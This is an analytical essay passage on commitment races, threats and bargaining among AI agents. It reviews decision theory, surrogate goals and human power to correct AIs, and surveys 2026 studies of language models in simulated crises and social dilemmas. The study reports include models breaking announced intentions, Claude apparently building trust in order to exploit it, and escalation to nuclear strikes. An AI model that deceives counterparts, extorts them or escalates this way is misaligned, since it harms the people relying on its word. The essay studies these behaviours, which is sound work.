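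The rule also makes war less likely when the two sides honestly disagree. If B applied it to A's demand for 66.7 units of energy, B would accept about three times in four, and the chance of war would fall from 100% to about 25%.

Wei Dai, who developed an influential theory of decision-making for AIs, is less sure that a good solution exists. Yudkowsky explained what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a general way of making decisions, even informally. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and believes that everyone else who has worked on it got stuck at about the same place. He thinks agents may not be able to do better than a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky answered that he had been describing what a solution should look like, and agreed that he didn't have one.

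An opponent can also counter Yudkowsky's rule by committing to punish anyone whose idea of a fair share gives it less than $6. A player who responds to incentives then has a reason to change its idea of fairness, and the race to commit starts again, this time over what counts as fair. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid rewarding this kind of escalation. His critics ask why agents with different origins and starting beliefs would all converge on the same policy. If they don't, a player that refuses to reward commitments will sometimes meet one that made its commitment anyway, and both will lose. Kokotajlo thinks agents that deserve to be called rational will probably handle this well, but he isn't confident that people will build such agents.

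### Deciding as if in advance

Dai's own theory is a form of updateless decision-making. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose a blackmailer releases a computer virus that will cost both him and an AI $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million. Once the virus is out, paying saves the AI $50 million. But a blackmailer who can predict the AI's response has a reason to release the virus only if the AI would pay, so an updateless AI refuses. An updateless traveller in the desert would pay the driver on reaching town, and so could truthfully promise to pay.

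An updateless agent gets the benefits of commitment without binding itself before each encounter. The other side must still be able to predict it, and its policy depends on the beliefs it starts with. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. If the agent starts out believing that most others will adjust to it, its best policy is to be stubborn, and it will stay stubborn even after discovering that its opponent is too. But its best policy may be to give in if it starts out believing that others have already committed. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs can therefore end up in conflict, just as two ordinary agents can. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is glad he couldn't bind himself to it.

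Before an agent knows whom it will meet, it has to decide how much to learn about others and how much of what it learns to ignore. Learning about others helps it respond to them, but ignoring that information makes them respond to it.

### The case that there is no hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that a superintelligent AI would not need to rush to commit. An agent has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, but it can choose when to look. Both sides can therefore think for as long as they like without looking, like a blindfolded driver in chicken, and then commit to something moderate.

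The post also proposes a penalty that grows with the size of the disagreement. Two agents split a pie, and each commits to a share without seeing the other's commitment. If both commit to 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, a small loss.

Larger disagreements cost much more. Under the same rule, if each agent asks for a share of D per cent, both end up with

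200 − 3D

per cent of the pie. Two agents that ask for 60 per cent get 20 each, and two that ask for two-thirds get nothing. The author relies on superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands closely. The two AIs with different ideas of fairness show how even careful agents might not.

Within days the author found what he called a possibly fatal flaw. An agent following this plan could make an exception and give way to any opponent that committed itself before realizing that the agent would make the exception. This avoids fights with such opponents, and it can't encourage others to become like them, since the exception applies only to those who didn't know about it. But if sensible agents add the exception, an agent can win by committing early and in ignorance, which the plan was supposed to make pointless. The author now claims only that the graded penalty can stop a small disagreement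 from becoming a disaster.

### Making conflict cheaper

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer took a different approach in 2022. They proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents agree to make conflict less destructive, but bargain exactly as they would have if it were still as destructive as before. They don't have to agree on what is fair to do this.

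Chicken shows why the second part is necessary. Suppose a safety system stops the cars whenever both drivers go straight, so each loses 2 instead of 10.

| | Each driver goes straight | Both go straight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash costs 10 | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| A crash costs 2, and the drivers adjust | 50% | 25% | −0.5 |
| A crash costs 2, and they drive as if it cost 10 | 10% | 1% | −0.02 |

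The safety system makes the drivers worse off if they respond to it, because they take so many more risks, but both gain if they are bound to their old behaviour.

One way of doing this is a surrogate goal. An AI changes its values so that it minds losing something harmless, such as a token, as much as it minds a real threat. An opponent can then threaten the token and expect the same concessions, but carrying out the threat does little damage if the AI refuses. Another method is a renegotiation program, which makes its usual demands, but if they lead to conflict with another program of the same kind, both propose a less destructive outcome and accept it if their proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that demand 50 and 80 per cent of the influence over a successor's values. Under their original programs, one of them would set off a doomsday device. With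 renegotiation, both still try to seize control, but neither uses the device.

Keeping demands at their old level is difficult. An agent that expects conflict to be mild has a reason to ask for more, just as the drivers do, and an opponent that foresees this may refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out what would reassure such an opponent. A 2024 paper by Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which every agent would choose to take part, but these include assumptions about beliefs and verification that might not hold.

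Timing may matter too, because a surrogate goal arguably works only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that sets its demands before it cares about threats to the token has less reason to avoid inflating them. The agenda also warns that developers could rule out the method by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give that approval, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify making this more certain. These methods reduce the damage when two commitments turn out to be incompatible, but they don't stop a commitment race.

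### Could people match an AI's power to commit?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that a group of people could copy any strategy an AI with hostile goals might use to gain influence over the long-run future, and have similar success if they had similar resources. If such an AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, the people who control the rest can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group does as well as the AI, people should keep about 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano also listed several ways the assumption could fail.

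Commitment may be a weakness in the argument, which is strongest when the players are dividing a fixed total. In a two-player game of that kind, commitment gains nothing. But if players can also destroy things, a small player that can make credible threats may get more than its share. People could threaten it in return, but that is not much use if carrying out the threat would hurt them far more. An AI that doesn't mind a ruined planet is like Schelling's fully insured driver, who has less to fear from a collision, and people can't protect themselves from the loss in the same way. A player that can do only a little harm can extract only a small concession, so commitment matters most between players of roughly similar power, or when destroying is much easier than building.

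People could also let their own AIs make commitments for them. But they will want to be able to correct those AIs, and anyone who can correct an AI can also release it from a commitment. An opponent could then ignore the AI and pressure the people, as the tailgating car in Conitzer's cartoon did with the passenger. People could compromise by binding an AI to a few narrow rules, such as never paying a blackmailer, and keeping the power to change everything else. Company bylaws and constitutions, which Duclaux and colleagues count among the devices that players can use to commit themselves, work in a similar way. They are public and hard to change quickly, but people can still amend them.

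Keeping the power to correct an AI also protects against binding it to something foolish. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues include commitment problems among seven factors that could make groups of AIs dangerous. Agents that can't make believable promises miss chances to cooperate, while agents that can make believable threats may use them for extortion or get stuck with a commitment they made by mistake. People who tried to match an AI's power to commit would also risk getting stuck with a mistaken commitment, and the faster they tried to match it, the less time they would have to notice the mistake.

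## Language models making threats and promises in games

The agents in a commitment race are still hypothetical, but during 2026 several researchers put real language models into games where players benefit from being believed. The models announced what they would do, threatened each other and wrote out their reasoning. Nothing forced them to do what they said, so the experiments are better evidence of how models use talk than of how they use commitment.

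### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports on a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack, with diplomatic protests, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes in between.

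Each model first assessed the situation and forecast the other side's move. It then wrote a signal stating what it intended to do, which could include a conditional threat, and separately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The other side saw the signal only on the next turn, together with the action. Unlike throwing out the steering wheel in chicken, a signal therefore couldn't change the other side's reply to the move it described. It could only affect the model's reputation or carry a threat about later turns.

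Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85 per cent of Claude's games, 71 per cent of Gemini's and 62 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns and Claude on 14 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never did. The instructions probably encouraged this strategy by describing one of the two leaders as unpredictable, although GPT-5.2 played that leader too.

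| | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's reliability depended on the level of conflict. At low levels, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, which began with a nuclear demonstration, its actions went beyond its signals 70 per cent of the time, and at high levels they did so 60 per cent. Payne thinks Claude was deliberately building trust to exploit it later. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an account for general readers, he quotes Claude writing that a "dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation", referring to an opponent's mistaken expectation of restraint.

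The percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. Payne sorted the turns by the action Claude took, and an action that goes far beyond its signal is more likely to fall in a higher group. He also counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal on a scale the models couldn't see. The conventional options are about 10 points apart, so a model could announce artillery exchanges, start an all-out conventional war and still be counted as matching its signal. Most of the nuclear options are more than 50 points apart. If Payne used the same rule for the breakdown by level, a one-step departure usually counted as a mismatch at the top of the ladder but not at the bottom.

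### Did the threats work?

Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 and often failed to back them up. Claude made 34 and was more likely to act on its warnings, but its success rate was hardly any better, at 29 per cent compared with 27.

Using nuclear weapons was even less effective. Payne's table lists 28 turns on which a model chose a limited nuclear strike or something higher and the game continued. The other side de-escalated after four of these, or 14 per cent. (The text of the paper gives 18 per cent. Payne's account for general readers gives 25 per cent, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals.)

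These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The threats helped if that rate was 15 per cent, but backfired if it was 40 per cent.

The rules of the simulation also discouraged giving way. Whichever side chose the more aggressive option usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. The scenarios described backing down as disastrous. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the game ended in mutual destruction only if both leaders ordered an all-out attack on the same turn. Leaders usually didn't risk an outcome like the crash in chicken, so ignoring a threat may often have been the best response. This may also explain why no model chose any of the eight concession options in any game.

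### Announcements that only some players believe

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five. The groups played six games, each for ten rounds, and the researchers ran every combination of game and group 20 times. In each round, every agent privately wrote down a plan. The agents then made public announcements one after another, which they could all read before privately choosing their actions.

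No model was consistently honest or dishonest. When all five agents were copies of the same model, Claude never broke its word in one game but broke it 62 per cent of the time in another. The rate ranged from 15 to 97 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 10 to 99 per cent for Llama. In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had already written the deviation into their private plans more than 90 per cent of the time. But a model's written plan may not be what drives its choice. The agents were also told to give their planned action and planned announcement separately, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ.

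Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, and each earned 2.00 per round. Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99.

The trouble began when different models ate together. The study's payoffs fit a simple rule. If k of the five diners order expensive meals, then

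cheap meal: 3 − 1.2k

expensive meal: 8 − 1.2k

Ordering the expensive meal instead of the cheap one adds 1.2 to each diner's share of the bill but gives the person who orders it 5 more in enjoyment, so a selfish diner always orders it. If the other four diners order expensive meals, the fifth gets a payoff of 2 by also ordering one and −1.8 by ordering a cheap one.

| One agent among four others | Single agent's average | Average of the other four |
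|---|---|---|
| Llama among GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama among Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude among GPT-5.2 agents | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The single agent in the first two rows announced first. Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to differences in how the models read announcements. Llama behaved as if the others' announcements were binding and ordered a cheap meal when they promised to order one, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated announcements as empty talk. If the other four always ordered expensive meals, the averages imply that Llama ordered a cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude. Each time it ordered a cheap meal, it lost 3.8 and saved each of the others 1.2. The gap appeared in the first round and didn't close over the ten rounds. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the other promises.

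Llama lost because it believed the other four players' promises to order cheap meals and was willing to order one in return. Belief alone can't explain its choice, because if the others had been bound to order cheap meals, Llama would have earned 6.8 from an expensive meal and only 3 from a cheap one. A binding promise would protect a player like this from being cheated, but it wouldn't persuade a selfish player to cooperate unless the promise depended on what that player did.

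In their first round together, Claude and GPT-5.2 usually both announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. Within a few rounds, both were truthfully announcing expensive meals, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. They still earned only 2.00, because neither was promising to order the cheap meal the other wanted.

The mismatch mattered much less in four of the other games, where the gap between the single agent and the rest never exceeded 0.45. It matters mainly when one player's cooperation directly raises the payoffs of those who don't cooperate.

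### Peace before anyone has read a message

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, May 2026) studies a game in which two agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for each agent are attacking alone, staying at peace, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played against a copy of itself 20 times under each set of rules.

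| | Games ending in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 of 80 | 51 |
| The same, with public messages | 34 of 80 | 33 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 of 80 | 59 |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 80 of 80 | 60 |

First-period wars fell from 51 to 33 when agents could send messages, even though an agent could not read the other's message until the second period. The drop must therefore come from knowing that messages were possible, perhaps because an agent that expects to be able to talk is more willing to wait. Chupilkin concludes instead that communication reduces war by letting agents signal and reciprocate, but nearly all the wars began before either agent could read a message. After a peaceful first period, only one game in each of these two versions ended in war.

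With the prospect of messages, wars in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, but wars in which one agent attacked another that was doing nothing rose from 25 to 27.

In one game, GPT-5 promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", but it could break this promise at any time. The promise would have been a good commitment if it had bound both agents. An agent that gave the warning could expect the other to attack at the same time, and both prefer peace to simultaneous attacks, so neither would have a reason to give the warning.

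### Models that swerve

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in April, using 38 games that included two versions of chicken. The paper's single index of risk-taking, based on how often a model chose the risky option, was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models, so most of them seem to have swerved almost every time.

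With the chicken payoffs used earlier, going straight is the better choice against any driver who goes straight less than 10 per cent of the time. A model that swerves this reliably is in the same position as a driverless car that always stops. Sixteen of the models mainly played each other, and each would often have earned more by going straight. But Affonso doesn't report results for individual opponents, so a few models may have adapted better than the index suggests. The game also gave the models no way to commit to going straight, as a driver could by throwing away the steering wheel.

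The same study found behaviour closer to a kept promise in games where cooperation benefits both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 played nearly tit for tat, cooperating 93 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4 or 5 per cent of the time after an opponent defected. In the tenth and last round, when nobody could punish a defection, it still cooperated 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54 per cent in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. An opponent who knew this might defect first. Claude's behaviour could make a promise credible, but Affonso can't rule out that Claude doesn't reason backwards from the last round.

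### Players too fixed to be led

A leader's commitment works only on a follower that responds to it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested for this response in five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the final total is below 120, they all lose their remaining savings with a known probability. Four of the five models contributed roughly 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, so every contribution was a loss. Several models could correctly identify which choice earned more at each level of risk, yet kept contributing the same amount.

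Huynh and colleagues also grouped each model with five scripted partners. When the partners never contributed, the model couldn't reach the target alone, and when they always gave the maximum, the partners reached it without the model's help. Contributing nothing was the best response in both cases, but no model did that. Two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled.

Followers that don't adjust, like these, can leave a leader worse off for committing. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent and one player visibly commits to contributing nothing. The other five can still reach the target by giving 24 each, which leaves them with 16 each, much better than missing the target. If they do, the leader keeps all 40. If they stick to 20 each, the pool stops at 100 and the leader's 40 units are worth 4 on average, compared with the 20 it would have kept by contributing its share.

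How rigidly the models behaved depended on their instructions. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk. GPT-5.6 Luna changed more and began giving little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

### Why frozen weights are not a commitment

None of the models in these five studies was committed to a policy. Their announcements didn't restrict what they could do, and an opponent could not inspect or rely on their habits, even when those habits were regular.

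A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine the odds of every answer to every possible input. Once a developer freezes them, the model stops learning from its games and those odds become a fixed policy. But the user chooses much of the input, and a small change to it can reverse the model's behaviour, so frozen weights alone do not commit the model to one way of playing. Chupilkin's Sonnet agents fought no wars in 20 games of unknown length, but they fought in all 20 games where the instructions said there would be exactly ten periods.

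An opponent who relies on a model's past behaviour can therefore make a serious mistake. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it showed restraint. With deadlines, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the nineteenth. GPT-5.2 instead chose to launch several nuclear strikes, and a random accident built into the simulation turned them into an all-out attack.

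Models also choose partly at random. This doesn't have to prevent commitment, because a leader can commit to the odds of each action, as airport police do with their patrols. But an operator who dislikes a model's answer can rerun the model until it gives a better one, and the final choices then no longer follow those odds.

The operator can also switch to another model. Affonso found that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent over four generations. A company that updated its negotiating software to the next version could unintentionally break the understandings its partners thought they had.

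Frozen weights could still be part of a commitment. An opponent with the same model and instructions could run the game thousands of times in advance to learn how likely each response was. An independent party could then make the commitment binding by running the real game once with those weights and instructions, so that the operator couldn't intervene.

### What a test of commitment would need

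The experiment needs a game in which commitment helps the leader, which rules out committing to an action in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The Up-Down game would work because committing to Down raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3. Software running the game could accept the leader's choice and refuse any later change. The experiment would vary whether the choice is locked and whether the follower sees it, to separate the effects of commitment from those of talk.

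| What the leader can do | Best choice | Follower's reply | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Up | Left | 2 |
| Announce Down but stay free to change | Up | Left | 2 |
| Lock in a choice the follower can't see | Up | Left | 2 |
| Lock in a choice the follower sees | Down | Right | 3 |

These are the predictions for selfish players who reason well. If models did as well in the second row as in the fourth, promises alone would be enough, perhaps because the leaders were honest or the followers trusting. If they did no better in the fourth row than in the others, either the leader didn't see the value of binding itself or the follower didn't respond. Pairing each model with a scripted partner would show which. Players should also face a new opponent every round, because otherwise a leader's reputation could make it credible without the lock.

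To test threats, the software would need to lock in a response rule, such as "if you play Left, I will play Down". Rounds with the same threat but no lock would show how often models carry out a punishment that lowers their own payoff. Rounds with no threat would provide the comparison missing from Payne's figures.

The open-source games described earlier, in which a language model writes a program that plays for it, already come close to this, as long as nobody can replace the program before it acts.

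An experimenter could test frozen weights in the same way. One group of followers would learn which model they faced, see its instructions and study a record of its past games. A second group would get the same information and also learn that the operator could change the instructions or run the model again. If both groups gave in equally often, followers would be treating the model's past behavior as a commitment, and an operator could exploit them by changing the instructions.
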